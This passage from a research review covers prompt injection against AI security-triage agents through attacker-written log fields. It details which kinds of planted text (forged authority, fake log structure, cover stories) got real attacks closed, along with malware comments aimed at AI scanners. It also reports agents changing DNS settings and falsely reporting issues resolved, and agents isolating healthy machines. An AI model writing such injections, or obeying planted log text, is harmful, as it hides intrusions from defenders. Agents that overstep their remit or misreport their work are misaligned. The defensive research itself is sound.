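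Each of the four models faced 40 intrusions. They took at least one containment action in 62.5% to 100% of them, and at least one wrong action, such as isolating a healthy machine, in 45% to 82.5%. GPT-5.2 acted earliest, at the fourth step on average. It acted in every intrusion and took at least one wrong action in 82.5% of them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually waited until the tenth or eleventh step and made the fewest mistakes, but it took no containment action in 15 of the 40 intrusions, although all were real. "Too readily" therefore describes some of the models better than others.

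Barnes planted misleading text in every scenario, so the text probably caused some of the wrong actions. The most effective type of text got models to act on planted details in 15% to 25% of cases. That is too rare to explain all the errors, but without scenarios free of planted text, nobody can say how many errors the models would have made anyway.

These results don't contradict the triage experiments, because the tasks differ so much. Barnes's agents faced a real attack every time and never had to decide whether an alert was harmless, so they could not make a false closure. The triage agents could not isolate a machine. The prompts also encouraged opposite responses. Canale's tells the model that legitimate activity often looks suspicious and gives several examples, while Barnes's lists every containment tool and shows how to use it. Each prompt may well encourage the error that its experiment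 found. None of the three studies tested this by giving one model the same incidents under both prompts.

Agents in both OpenSec and ALERT-BENCH took the action the task offered before they had good grounds for it. In OpenSec, models had checked trustworthy evidence about the machine or account in question before only 38% to 54% of their containment actions. In ALERT-BENCH, agents closed alerts after searches that found nothing.

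### What rewards can and cannot explain

Barnes gives an agent one point for each correct containment action and deducts half a point for each wrong one, up to a limit, but deducts nothing for letting the attacker continue. An agent can therefore score well by trying almost everything. Sonnet 4.5, the most restrained of the four models, scored lowest. The scoring cannot explain how the models behaved, though, because Barnes tested them as they were, without training them on the scores. The same is true of the Gemini models in Canale's main test.

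Rewards affect a model's behavior once it is trained on them. Canale first trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on alerts with the correct answers attached (supervised training). Canale then applied reinforcement learning, in which the model produces eight answers to each alert and training makes the higher-scoring answers more likely. Canale left ten of the 26 attack types out of training to test how the model handled unfamiliar attacks.

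| Training | Familiar attack alerts closed | Unfamiliar attack alerts closed | False positives closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, one pass through the data | 11% | 36% | 89% |
| Supervised, two passes | 2% | 13% | 89% |
| One pass, then reinforcement learning (six runs) | 14–34% | 43–86% | 94–99% |

All six reinforcement-learning runs made the model close more attacks than before, especially unfamiliar ones. A second pass of ordinary training made it close fewer, without increasing false positives.

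The scoring may explain this. Apart from some smaller terms for citing the right events, the model gained 1 point for closing a harmless alert and lost 1 for closing an attack. Sending an alert for review scored 0.5 if it was an attack and nothing if it was harmless. If the model puts the probability of an attack at *p*, closing scores (1 − *p*) − *p*, or 1 − 2*p*, on average, and review scores 0.5*p*. Closing therefore scores higher whenever *p* is below 0.4. This rewards the model for closing an alert that has a one-in-three chance of being an attack, even though a security team would want that alert reviewed.

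Canale tested the idea by raising the penalty for closing an attack from 1 point to 5, which lowers the break-even probability to about 15%. The share of unfamiliar attack alerts closed fell from 57% to 43% in one run but rose from 68% to 70% in the other. This mixed result is partly due to the training method, which scores each answer relative to the other seven and then rescales the differences. If seven answers are "review" and one is "close", the closure gets the same rescaled score whether the penalty is 1 or 5. The incentive explanation therefore remains a hypothesis.

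When Canale trained the model on all the attack types, however, reinforcement learning lowered the share of attack alerts closed from 27% to 16%, in a single run. So a company that tested its new agent only on the attacks in its own records could see an improvement and miss that the agent had become worse at handling other attacks.

### What honest mistakes look like

Many mistakes made without manipulation happen because the agent never saw the relevant evidence. In Canale's test, the limit of 25 events cut the attack out of six of the 65 real alerts, so the model had only the surrounding activity to judge. When Canale withheld background about roles, working hours and devices, the share of attacks that flash-lite passed to analysts fell from 30% to 21%. AIDA's one miss in the second recording also involved missing evidence. The investigator searched for a web address that appeared only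 once and found only the original alert, and neither of the other two models flagged a problem.

People also treat a lack of evidence of an attack as evidence that there was none. In March 2023 attackers slipped malicious code into the desktop app of 3CX, a company whose phone software more than 600,000 organisations used. SentinelOne (2023), a security vendor, saw a spike in detections from 22 March, and its software quarantined the installers. TechTarget's *3CX desktop app compromised, abused in supply chain attack* reports that when customers asked about the warnings on 3CX's forum, moderators appeared to blame SentinelOne. CRN's *3CX Attack Shows The Dangers Of ‘Alert Fatigue’ For Cybersecurity* reports that 3CX checked the app on VirusTotal, which scans files with many antivirus programs, got an "all clear" and took the warning for a false positive. CrowdStrike, another security company,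 publicly identified the attack on 29 March, a week after the first detections.

The customers dismissed the warning without anyone persuading them to. They expected to have 3CX's software on their machines, and many had seen security tools wrongly flag legitimate programs before. One case can't show how often people make this mistake, and neither Canale nor Tsegai and colleagues had human analysts triage the alerts the agents handled, so it is unclear whether the agents did worse than people would have.

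Agents also make mistakes when they can see the evidence, because the attack resembles something harmless. In a later test, one version of Canale's small model missed 15 attacks. In eight of them, a service read an unusually large amount of data, as backups do every night, or contacted other services for the first time, as a newly launched service does.

Unfamiliar attacks are harder to separate from look-alikes than the training results suggest. Of the 83 alerts about unfamiliar attacks, 56 involved someone using emergency access when there was no emergency. After reinforcement learning, the model closed between 41 and 55 of those 56 alerts in the runs Canale describes. The model had never seen this attack in training, and the attack looks almost exactly like an engineer fixing an outage, so either could explain the result. The attack can be recognized because no incident was open at the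 time. The log also has a field for the reason, which the person requesting access fills in.

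## What must an attacker write to get a real attack closed?

An intruder can write to the agent through the reason field for emergency access, among other places. When Canale let a simulated attacker fill in this field, a plausible story about routine maintenance, containing no instructions, got each of the two Gemini models to close an emergency-access case. The orders usually associated with prompt injection, such as a line telling the model to call the alert harmless, rarely worked on the same models.

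### The attack writes its own log entry

An attacker can deliver a prompt injection to a triage agent through the attack itself, because the defender's own software records the attack and passes the record to the agent. Prompt injections are usually harder to deliver. To mislead an assistant that reads web pages, for example, an attacker has to plant text on a page and hope the assistant visits it. Pandey and Bhujang (2026) point out in *Poisoning the Watchtower* that a single web request can carry both the attack and the text meant to excuse it. The sender needs no account and no access to the internal network.

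An outside attacker can choose the URL and body of a request, the user-agent string, and the username in a failed login. An intruder already inside can write more. Canale's attacker also controlled command lines, the names of its own programs, and the reasons given for access requests.

An attacker can also plant text in logs by causing errors. *When AIOps Become “AI Oops”* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues) describes a tool that sends faulty requests to a public website until the application logs an error that quotes part of the request. A burst of further errors can then raise the alert that starts the agent. The agents attacked in the paper repair IT systems and don't triage security alerts, but they read much the same logs. *Architecting the Secure AI-SOC* (Gazani, Kounoupidis and colleagues, 2026) describes a slower route through public threat feeds, where anyone can report a suspicious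 address and attach a description. Text planted in the description would stay there until an alert led the SIEM to look up the address.

Planted text does not always reach the model. Canale's software limited the model to 25 events and cut the free text of each to 400 characters. In *The blind sentinel*, from the Emerging Evaluations Project, the summariser searches the logs for relevant entries, and the model reads only what the search returns. When one poisoned entry was among 100 logs, the search never returned it and the attack never worked. Seymour's *Poisoning the SOC*, a Salesforce poster at the hacker conference DEF CON 34, catalogued which attacker-written fields reach a production SIEM and tested whether text in each field steered the agents built on top of the SIEM, but the abstract gives no rates.

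### Five kinds of text

The experiments use many wordings, but nearly all of them fall into five types.

| Type | What the text looks like |
|---|---|
| Direct order | An instruction to ignore earlier instructions or to call the activity harmless |
| Forged authority | A remark, apparently from the security team, that someone has already cleared the activity |
| Forged structure | A false end to the log entry, followed by what looks like a finished verdict |
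| Disguised text | An order in encoded form, in look-alike letters or with invisible characters |
| Cover story | An innocent explanation of the activity, with no verdict and no instruction |

Forged authority and cover stories can overlap, since a cover story may mention that a colleague approved the work. But forged authority is about how to label the alert, while a cover story is about what happened on the machine, which is what the agent is trying to find out.

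### Pandey and Bhujang's experiment

Pandey and Bhujang tested every type in the table except cover stories. For each condition they generated 200 log entries, of which 120 recorded attacks and 80 recorded harmless activity. The attacks included SQL injection, which inserts database commands into a web request, and login attempts with stolen passwords. In each attack entry, they planted text in one field that an attacker could write to. They then gave the entries to gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024.

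The model had one of three tasks. It classified the entry, summarised it or recommended a response. An attack on the classification succeeded if the model answered "benign". An attack on the response succeeded if the model recommended doing nothing or argued against escalating. For summaries the test was broader, and counted any that followed the planted text, left out the attack or ended with a false all-clear. With no defence in place, the planted text succeeded this often:

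| Type of text | Classification | Summary | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct order | 0% | 7% | 9% |
| Forged authority | 68% | 49% | 34% |
| Forged structure | 17% | 96% | 39% |
| Disguised text | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The experiment did not measure how often gpt-4o-mini mislabels these attacks as benign when the entries contain no planted text. The model labeled none of the entries containing direct orders as benign, which suggests that such mistakes are rare. This is an imperfect control, because a direct order might itself have made the model more likely to flag an entry, but most of the 68% is probably due to the forged authority.

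The zeros for disguised text are weaker evidence than they seem, because Pandey and Bhujang only put a label in front of ordinary words to make them look encoded. In *Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy*, Koutidis, Kekatos and colleagues (2026) used real disguises, including Base64, Cyrillic letters that resemble Latin ones, and invisible characters. However, they tested something different, which was whether a model recognises planted text when its job is to look for it. An undefended 14-billion-parameter model recognised 25% of 200 examples, and only 13% of those in Base64. Adding NeMo Guardrails, an off-the-shelf screening layer, raised the total to 94.5% and the Base64 figure to 100%, with one false alarm in 1,000 harmless log lines.

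Koutidis and colleagues also wrote a simple filter that uses no language model, and it caught all 50 disguised examples. They designed it for those disguises, so a new one might get past it. Still, a disguise leaves odd characters or encodings in the log that a filter can look for. The planted text came from public collections of harmful chatbot requests, so none of these figures measures how often cases were closed.

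### What the defences changed

Pandey and Bhujang then repeated everything with three defences. Structured prompting labels each field and tells the model that field values are untrusted data. Sanitising adds a filter that removes suspicious phrases. Constrained output uses the structured prompt without the filter and makes the model choose from a few fixed answers.

| Defence | Forged authority, classification | Forged structure, summary | Average over all texts and tasks |
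|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68% | 96% | 26.6% |
| Structured prompting | 15% | 75% | 17.3% |
| Sanitising | 22% | 27% | 13.2% |
| Constrained output | 33% | 38% | 11.8% |

Constrained output has the lowest average, but for classification it let through twice as much forged authority as structured prompting alone. The margin of error is seven to nine points, so the difference between 15% and 22% may be noise, but the one between 15% and 33% probably isn't. Pandey and Bhujang suggest that the model has already taken the remark from the "security team" into account by the time it is limited to a fixed set of answers, and that the narrower choice then tips more decisions toward benign. Forged structure was even harder to reduce in classification, staying between 16% and 22% under every defence.

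The averages also make the defences look more effective than they are, because half of the texts included are direct orders and disguised text. These hardly worked even without the defences, and an attacker who had done any testing would drop both. For forged authority and forged structure alone, average success fell from about half to just under a quarter with the defences in place.

### Why summaries matter for resolution notes

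Summaries were much easier to corrupt than classifications. A classifier picks one label, and an obvious attack signature may be enough to determine it. A summariser also selects which facts to mention and how strongly to state them, so planted text has more to influence. In one example, gpt-4o-mini described a log entry containing an unmistakable SQL injection as routine application traffic.

The corrupted summaries rarely had an explicit "benign" label. Most omitted the attack or played it down. A monitoring program that searched for false "benign" labels would have missed nearly all of them.

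An agent that classifies an alert correctly may still summarize it in a resolution note that omits the intrusion. Both people and software may read that note. *Toward Autonomous SOC Operations* (2026) describes a system that recommends closure codes for ServiceNow tickets. For each new ticket, the system retrieves the most similar past cases and adds them to the model's prompt. If one of those cases contained a corrupted note, the attacker's version of events could influence the codes recommended for later tickets, even if the attacker wrote nothing more.

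An attacker's text seems to work far less often when the model has many other logs to read. Emerging Evaluations Project ran its summariser 2,250 times with five small open models, using text in the user-agent field meant to make the summary list the attacker's email address as a contact for the incident. The text succeeded in 16.1% of runs overall. The rate was 60.4% with ten logs and one poisoned entry, but zero with fifty logs, even though the search gave the model the poisoned entry every time. Using several poisoned entries among ten logs, instead of one, lowered the rate to 13.6%.

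Planted text has less effect among a large volume of logs, but triage narrows the evidence. An agent investigating one alert may read only a few entries, including some the attacker wrote. Pandey and Bhujang's model processed each entry separately, which may partly explain their high figures.

### Whether direct orders still work

Pandey and Bhujang also built a simple simulated analyst, with success rates taken from earlier research on prompt injection. It predicted that direct orders would succeed in 92% of undefended classifications, but none succeeded against the real model. Developers have had years to train models against the best-known phrases, so older results are a poor guide to how well direct orders work now.

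Canale's paired test had a similar result with newer models. Canale generated the same simulated days twice, once with planted text and once without, to trace any difference in a verdict to the text. The text took five fixed forms, including orders, a fake tool call and a request to switch off alerting. When Canale put it into half of the writable fields, flash-lite encountered it in 13 attack cases and Gemini 4 in 7, and neither model closed a case because of it.

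In a harsher version, Canale put such text everywhere the intruder could write in the attack's own log entries. With the text added, flash-lite closed one extra case but left open three that it had closed without the text. Gemini 4 closed none and raised cases with planted text to "malicious". About 10% of verdicts flipped for other reasons, so even the one extra closure may have been chance.

Barnes found the same order of difficulty in OpenSec, the incident-response test described earlier. Text written to fit the incident worked in 15% to 25% of cases, compared with 0% to 7% for obvious overrides and 0% to 10% for elaborate or multilingual text.

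Attacks succeeded far more often in other experiments. Karanjai, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Context Contamination in LLM Analysis of Network Security Logs*, planted instructions in 2,569 log entries and succeeded 83.4% of the time on average against three production models with no defences. Splitting the text across several entries, so that no single entry looked suspicious to a filter, still worked 76.4% of the time. With several layers of defence, 8.4% of attacks got through. These averages combine four goals (hiding malicious activity, raising false alarms, leaking information and taking over the output), so 83.4% is not a rate of false closures.

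The choice of model probably accounts for some of the disagreement. In *LogJack*, Shah (2026) planted commands in cloud logs and measured how often debugging agents ran them word for word. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never did, while Llama 3.3 70B, an open model, did so 86.2% of the time. When explicitly instructed not to execute fixes, most models never ran the commands, but Llama still did in 30% of trials. Assuming that an attacker's direct orders no longer work would be unwise, especially for a company that runs a small open model on its own machines to save money or keep its logs private.

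### Cover stories

Fixed phrases are an easy test because a real attacker can change the wording, so Canale ran a second experiment with an attacker that adapts. It used 46 recorded attack cases in which the intruder controlled at least one field. A language model, again flash-lite, wrote text for those fields, saw the triage model's verdict and tried again if the case stayed open. The attacker had up to eight tries per case against flash-lite and four against Gemini 4. Canale stopped the Gemini 4 test after 28 cases to limit costs.

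| Triage model | Closed with no added text | Cases left to attack | Closed after 1 try | After 4 tries | After 8 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 flash-lite | 19 of 46 | 27 | 22% | 37% | 56% |
| Gemini 4 | 4 of 28 | 24 | 17% | 17% | – |

Including attacks each model would have closed anyway, flash-lite closed about 34 of 46 and Gemini 4 about 8 of 28. The triage instructions were the same as in the rest of Canale's study and told the model to treat every field value as untrusted data, never as an instruction.

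The texts that got real attacks closed made the activity look legitimate. In one, the name of the intruder's program suggested an approved debugging session. In others, a command looked like a routine health check, or a request for emergency access gave maintenance work as the reason. None addressed the model or mentioned a verdict.

Gemini 4's 17% is only four cases out of 24, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 7% to 36%. Canale also reports no control in which the attacker adds neutral text, and since some verdicts flip for no clear reason, the story may not have caused one or two of the four closures. But the attacker was itself a small, cheap model, and a better writer might get more cases closed.

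Most attempts failed. The triage model classified the case as malicious in 85% of attempts against flash-lite and 81% against Gemini 4. Many of the tested cases may have looked malicious from the start, because the experiment left out every case that the model had closed without added text. These rates therefore don't show that a bad cover story gives the attacker away.

*ALIBI* (Choi, Jung and colleagues, 2026) found a much larger effect in malware analysis. It tested models that read a description of a program's contents and decide whether it is malicious. The researchers added a block of text to each malicious program without changing what the program did. The text, which never ran, presented the program as part of a real security product and explained its suspicious abilities as normal for such a product. Gemini 2.5 Pro had correctly identified 35 of the programs as malicious. Direct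 orders changed none of those verdicts, but the cover story changed 30 to benign.

GPT-5.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 were more resistant, but both often lowered the severity and reported less confidence, even when they kept the verdict. The same story was less effective on Linux programs, where Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted it for 16 of 40.

Choi and colleagues argue that the attacker's story has to explain the evidence. Calling the program harmless, or academic research, doesn't explain why it records keystrokes. Calling it security software makes the suspicious features look expected, because security software does watch keyboards and inspect other programs. Canale's winning texts fit this pattern, since debuggers do attach to running programs and engineers do use emergency access for repairs.

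Prompt injection filters may not help much against such text. Pasquini and colleagues planted false explanations of a technical fault, which led agents running GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 to choose a harmful repair, such as installing an outdated, vulnerable version of a program. The planted text got past filters from Microsoft and Meta.

### Why calling the text data does not make it true

A model told to treat fields as data, and so not to obey text in them, can still believe that text. It can follow the instruction perfectly, treat the intruder's cover story as evidence about the case, and close the case because of it. Pandey and Bhujang's results are consistent with this. Labelling the fields as untrusted cut the success of forged authority in classification from 68% to 15%, presumably because much of its effect came from looking like guidance from a colleague, which a cover story does not rely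 on.

If the instruction also told the model to give no weight to anything an outsider can write, the agent would send many more harmless alerts to analysts, because honest employees use the same fields. An engineer who fixes an outage at night, for example, explains it in the reason field for emergency access. Pasquini and colleagues built a defence that removes user-written content from the logs, and it stopped their attacks without making the agents worse at their work. It succeeded because such content matters little when the task is to find out why a server is slow, but in security triage the command an intruder typed is often the main evidence.

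Past experience can also mislead an agent. Suppose, using invented numbers, that half of all emergency-access alerts are attacks, and that 60% of engineers but only 5% of intruders cite a ticket number. Among alerts with a ticket number, the share of attacks is 5 / (5 + 60), or about 8%, so an agent that trusts ticket numbers will usually be right. Once every intruder cites one, the share rises to 100 / (100 + 60), or about 63%. A ticket number is then slight evidence of an attack, but an agent that relies on older cases would still count it as evidence against one.

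An agent would benefit from evidence that the attacker did not write. *Poisoned Playbooks* (2026) studied agents that look up public write-ups of software flaws, some of which contained false claims. Whether an agent adopted a false claim depended more on what evidence it had to challenge the claim than on how difficult the flaw was. The study sorts claims into those an agent can check against files it has, those it must judge from the model's general knowledge, and those it could check only with evidence it cannot see.

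An agent that can search the ticket system can easily check a ticket number. The prompt in Canale's adaptive test included whether an employee was on call, but the model could not look up tickets, so it could not distinguish a real number from an invented one. Access to the tickets would have exposed an invented number, but not a ticket that the intruder had opened from a stolen account.

Asking a model to verify claims is less effective. Choi and colleagues tried a prompt that did this, and Gemini 2.5 Pro still called 42.9% of the malicious programs benign, about half as many as without it. The model saw only a description of the file, so it probably had little to check the claims against.

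### Whether the attacker can see the verdict

Canale's attacker learned the verdict after every try. A real intruder normally can't see the victim's case system and would have to guess the verdict from what happens next. If the security team blocks the intruder's account, the cover story has failed. If nothing happens, the agent may have closed the case, the alert may be waiting in a queue, or analysts may be watching quietly.

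The retries are also unrealistic because Canale replayed the same recorded case each time, so a failed attempt had no consequences for the attacker. In a real company, each failure would leave an open alert, usually one the agent had called malicious. An intruder who succeeded on the eighth try would have left seven such alerts in the queue, so defenders could still catch the attack. The 56% for flash-lite is therefore better read as the success rate of an attacker who can practise elsewhere first.

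An attacker may be able to practice by buying the same product, or by building an imitation from a public model and a guess at the instructions. To test whether texts written against one model work on another, Canale tried 227 texts written against the Gemini models on a small model trained with supervised training and reinforcement learning. That model closed 15% of the cases with no added text and between 13% and 21% with the transferred texts, so a typical text made little difference. Among the 34 cases for which Canale had texts, the number closed rose from 5 to 11 if the attacker could pick the best text for each, but an attacker without access to the target would not know which text to pick.

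An attacker who writes one sensible cover story and never learns the result has a real chance of success, at least against the models in these studies. On the first try, before the attacker had any feedback, Flash-lite closed 22% of the remaining cases and Gemini 4 closed 17%. Three more tries got no further cases closed by Gemini 4. Choi and colleagues also fixed their text in advance and used it once per program.

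### From verdicts to changes in the case

Most of these experiments score a model's text output, and a few score a simulated action. None reports how often planted text changed a record in a working case system. Pandey and Bhujang explicitly assume a model that cannot call tools or alter the SIEM, and Canale's cases close only inside the simulation.

Most experiments that do include actions concern containment, as Barnes's does. The system built by Koutidis and colleagues lets the model propose actions such as blocking an address, stopping a process or disabling a user, but not closing a case. Gazani and colleagues name access to ticket systems and SOAR platforms as a danger, but their prototype can only block an address, delete a file, stop a process or take no action. Seymour's work on a real pipeline comes closest to covering case closure, since the effects it describes include suppressed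 detections.

Some triage agents, such as Microsoft's, can resolve an alert without approval, so text that changed the verdict would probably change the case as well. If an agent only drafts a recommendation, an analyst would still have to accept it before the case changed.

A bigger gap is that none of these experiments tests whether planted text can get two incidents merged. Defender merges some incidents automatically, so an intruder might also influence a merge by choosing which machine to attack, without persuading a model.

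There is slightly more evidence on downgrades. Pandey and Bhujang found them in fewer than 8% of cases in every classification condition, so successful attacks on gpt-4o-mini mostly produced a "benign" verdict. The stronger models that Choi and colleagues tested more often kept the verdict but lowered the severity. If triage agents behave the same way, better models may turn some false closures into downgrades, which are harder to notice. However, Choi and colleagues measured severity in a malware report, and an agent would still have to copy that rating into the case.

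## Has this happened outside the laboratory?

Attackers have tried. Since 2025, security companies have found dozens of malicious programs that contain text addressed to AI tools, and they linked two of these programs to groups aligned with Russia and North Korea. Researchers have also used planted text to make commercial agents change an organisation's settings. But as of 6 December 2026, none of these discoveries and demonstrations includes a confirmed case of an attacker getting a deployed agent to close, downgrade or merge a real incident.

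### Malware with text for AI analysts

In early June 2025, an anonymous user in the Netherlands uploaded a program to VirusTotal. It contained text ordering any AI model that read the code to forget its instructions and reply that it had found no malware. Check Point Research's *In the Wild* (2025) reports that when the company gave the code to two OpenAI models, o3 and GPT-4.1, both ignored the order and continued the analysis. The program looked unfinished, since it printed the data it collected instead of sending it to anyone, so it may only have been an experiment.

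The same sample is the only malware Nakajima shows in *The Dark Side of Autonomy*, a talk at the 2026 Black Hat Asia conference. The talk's other example is a demonstration by the security company Sygnia, in which comments in a script caused an AI summary to leave out a password-stealing tool. The talk therefore adds laboratory evidence but no second case from a real attacker.

Other researchers have since found many more samples. Fetterman (2026), in *Ignore all instructions and read this blog*, counted 84 that Cisco's research group Talos collected between January 2025 and July 2026, across four families of malware. The first family, FRUITSHELL, gives an outsider control of a machine. A comment at the top falsely states that the script only generates prime numbers, so AI tools needn't analyse it. Nine other scripts, from at least four actors, contain the same comment word for word. This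 shows that attackers thought the trick worth copying, but copying a comment takes no effort, so it is weak evidence that the trick works. In Talos's tests, the best techniques helped the attacker in about 35% of runs.

A malware sample in a collection may never have reached a victim. Kovacs (2026), in *AI Speeds Up Malware Development, Not Its Success Rate*, reports that Palo Alto Networks examined 405 malware samples linked to AI and found that only 12 had reached computers in real use. The 405 samples cover every kind of link to AI, so the share may differ for malware that tries to mislead AI tools.

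At least one such text has appeared in an attack on a real target. ESET's *GuardBreaker* (2026) describes a script that the Russia-aligned group UAC-0099 used in the early stages of an attack in Ukraine. A comment in the script asked for help building a nuclear weapon. The group apparently hoped that an AI scanner would refuse the request and stop reading before it reached the malicious code. ESET took this as a sign that the attackers expected an AI system among the target's defences. This is evidence of their intent, but it doesn't show whether the comment worked.

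SentinelLABS's *macOS.Gaslight* (2026) describes a similar attempt in a Mac program that the researchers linked with high confidence to North Korea-aligned activity. The program contained 38 fake system messages about expired credentials, full disks and other failures, meant to make an AI tool abandon its analysis. SentinelLABS studied the program's code but did not test the messages on a model.

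In *The malware that wants your AI scanner to look away*, Cohen (2026) tested a text designed to cause a refusal, taken from Shai-Hulud, a worm that spreads through public software packages. Claude refused to analyse the file in every setup Cohen tried. Gemini's safety filter blocked the answer when Cohen used the programming interface, but its chatbot identified the malware. ChatGPT, DeepSeek and a Qwen model running locally detected both the malware and the planted text.

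Whether a refusal helps the attacker depends on the software around the model. If the software sends unanswered files to a person, the attacker has drawn attention to the file. But if it treats "no answer" as "nothing found", the malware passes even though no model classified it as harmless. The agents tested by Tsegai and colleagues made a similar mistake when they closed alerts after searches that returned nothing.

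All these texts targeted tools that judge a file or a script. A triage agent may use such a tool's verdict as evidence, but the agent would still have to accept the verdict and record it in the case.

### A forensic agent that reported no threat

Nakajima's own experiment is closer to triage. An AI agent used Velociraptor, a tool that collects evidence from machines, to investigate a Windows computer that an attacker had broken into. The attacker had created a scheduled task, a program that Windows starts at set times. The task's settings included a fake end to the data record, followed by an order that seemed to come from a security administrator.

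Nakajima measured how often this text hid the malicious task from the agent's findings. He tested four models with four versions of the analyst's request, 50 times each:

| Analyst's request | gpt-oss-120B | Qwen3-235B | Gemini 2.5 flash-lite | Gemini 2.5 flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fill in a fixed report form | 12% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Concise evaluation | 34% | 100% | 44% | 10% |
| Brief review | 96% | 100% | 72% | 34% |
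| Casual question | 74% | 98% | 88% | 0% |

The same injected text never worked on Qwen3-235B with one request and always worked with two others. A vendor's single figure for resistance to prompt injection may therefore be of little use for predicting how the agent behaves when an analyst words the task differently.

Nakajima credits the fixed form with the low rates in the first row. But that request also set out the investigation step by step, which may have helped as much as the form did. Pandey and Bhujang's results for forged authority also showed that a strict format is not always the best protection.

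Nakajima also looked at restricting the agent's permissions in Velociraptor. A more limited role prevented attacks in which the agent ran commands for the intruder, but not attacks that hid evidence, because the agent needs no special permission to report that it found nothing. The experiment ended with that report and no case changed, though an analyst who trusted the report might well have closed one.

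### Ghostjacking

In August 2026, the security startup Tenet demonstrated an attack in which agents did make changes. One version begins with a web request that Cloudflare, which filters traffic for websites, correctly blocks as malicious. Cloudflare's log records the request word for word, including text the attacker put in the user-agent field. When an analyst asks an agent to review the event, the agent reads that text, changes the organisation's DNS settings, which determine where its web and email traffic goes, and reports the issue as resolved, according to SecurityWeek's *‘Ghostjacking’ Attack Uses Poisoned Logs to Turn AI Agents Bad*.

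Tenet reported that its attack succeeded nine times in ten against Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. SC Media's *‘GhostJacking’ attack turns error logs into indirect prompt injections* adds that the agent was running Claude Sonnet 4.6 and that the planted text looked like the output of a security scanner. If Tenet made only ten attempts, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 60% to 98%. Even 60% is far higher than in Shah's test, where the same model never ran the commands planted in cloud logs, though the two tests differed in both the task and the planted text. Tenet also had one AI agent write attacks against another and, much like Canale's adaptive attacker, revise them after each refusal until the second agent complied.

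Tenet showed similar attacks through Datadog and Sentry, two services that record software errors. In the Sentry version, an attacker submits a false error report with a harmful "fix". Sentry's agent, Seer, repeats the fix as its own conclusion, and a coding agent that relies on Seer then runs the attacker's code. A triage agent's notes could mislead a second agent in the same way.

The number of exposed organisations is uncertain. Infosecurity Magazine's *“Ghostjacking” Exploits AI Agents’ Trusted Access to Evade Firewall Controls* (2026) states that half of Fortune 500 companies are vulnerable. That figure seems to reflect how many of them use the affected services, but the Cloudflare attack also requires an agent with permission to change settings. SC Media reports only 48 organisations with a potentially susceptible Cloudflare setup.

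According to PointGuard AI's *GhostJacking Turns Trusted Security Alerts Into Agent Commands* (2026), all the reported attacks were controlled laboratory tests. Two months earlier, Tenet Security's *A Fake Bug Report Hijacks Your AI Coding Agent* (2026) reported more than 100 agents acting on planted error reports. Because those were coding agents, this is evidence that agents act on planted text, but not that planted text leads them to close security cases.

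Ghostjacking is nevertheless the closest of these demonstrations to tricking an agent into closing an incident. The attacker's text arrives in a security log, a person asks for a routine review, and the agent uses its own permissions to do what the attacker wants. An agent that will redirect a company's email might also change a case's status, which looks far less drastic, but Tenet did not test this. The agent told the analyst that the issue was resolved, but no case system recorded it as closed. Its instructions also matter, because someone had asked it to review and fix problems, whereas a triage agent mainly decides whether there is a problem.

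### LevelBlue's altered summaries

LevelBlue's *Rogue AI Agents In Your SOCs and SIEMs* demonstrates a smaller change. A consultant at the security company put instructions into logs of web requests, remote logins and failed Windows logins. In each case, an AI summary gave a false address in place of the attacker's. The Windows summary also listed a payroll computer as the source of the login attempt, which could send analysts to investigate the wrong machine.

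The consultant had read that Windows usernames could have only 20 characters, but the log of failed logins recorded 120 in the username field and another 120 in the domain field, which left room for a long instruction. Microsoft decided that this didn't need an immediate fix.

These are proofs of concept that used unnamed models, a two-sentence prompt and very short log extracts. LevelBlue gives no success rates and did not test a commercial triage product, and no agent wrote to a case. A false address could still contribute to a false closure, because a second agent that searched for that address would probably find nothing.

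### What the lack of a confirmed case can show

When an attacker manipulates an agent into closing an alert, the company loses the alert that would normally start an investigation. It may still discover the intrusion through another alert or a ransom demand, but someone then has to find the old alert and ask why the agent closed it. The easiest explanation is model error, because models often close alerts about real attacks without being manipulated, and investigators who stop there will record it as that. Even if they find planted text and can show that it changed the verdict, the company still has to decide whether to publish an embarrassing story.

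Suppose, using invented numbers, that companies discover half of the intrusions behind induced closures, examine the agent's decision in 40% of those, identify the text as the cause in 30% of the decisions they examine, and publish 20% of the cases they identify. The chance that any one induced closure becomes public is then 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.2, or 1.2%. The chance of no public report would be about 55% after 50 induced closures and about 0.2% after 500. With these numbers, the absence of public reports would be good evidence that there haven't been hundreds of induced closures, but almost no evidence that there haven't been a few dozen.

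A security vendor that finds a case may be more likely than this to publish it. Companies that sell protection for AI agents would benefit from announcing the first confirmed induced closure, and several already publish much weaker findings. But a case may have appeared somewhere that these companies did not mention, or in a report without being described as prompt injection.

The attempts found so far are also an unrepresentative sample. Fetterman searched for malware containing language meant to influence AI analysis, and Koi, a security company, trained its scanner to look for code written to manipulate AI tools. Such searches are good at finding direct orders but much less likely to find cover stories.

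### Easier ways to go unnoticed

Attackers arguably have little need to persuade an agent. Canale's detection software missed nearly half of the simulated attacks, and many real alerts go uninvestigated. An intruder also can't be sure that an AI agent will read the log or have permission to close the case.

Cloudflare's experience supports this view. In March 2026, the company found scripts on its platform with thousands of lines of notices assuring AI reviewers, in several languages, that the code was safe. Cloudflare's *Threat report* (2026) describes a follow-up test of seven models on 100 scripts that the company knew to be malicious or abusive. The size of the file mattered far more than the notices:

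| Size of script | Detected with no notices | Detected with 20 notices |
|---|---|---|
| Under 100 KB | 94.1% | 99.0% |
| Over 3 MB | 17.6% | 12.3% |

The large scripts contained so much harmless code that the models often missed the harmful part. An attacker could gain more by adding ordinary software libraries than by adding reassuring notices. Cloudflare also found that detection fell from 67% to 53% when notices made up less than 1% of a file, but file size probably explains much of this drop, since a few notices are a smaller share of a large file. Adding 20 notices lowered one cheaper model's detection rate from 90% to 67%, but did not lower the rate for any of the three strongest models.

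Text addressed to an AI can also give an attacker away. Koi found a malicious package on npm, a public library of JavaScript code, because it contained a line claiming that the code was legitimate. Koi doesn't know whether that line ever fooled a security tool. The package had stayed available for simpler reasons. Another group flagged an earlier version in February 2024, but npm did not remove the package, and the vulnerability databases did not list the new versions the attacker kept releasing. Nearly two years after the first warning, the package had almost 17,000 downloads.

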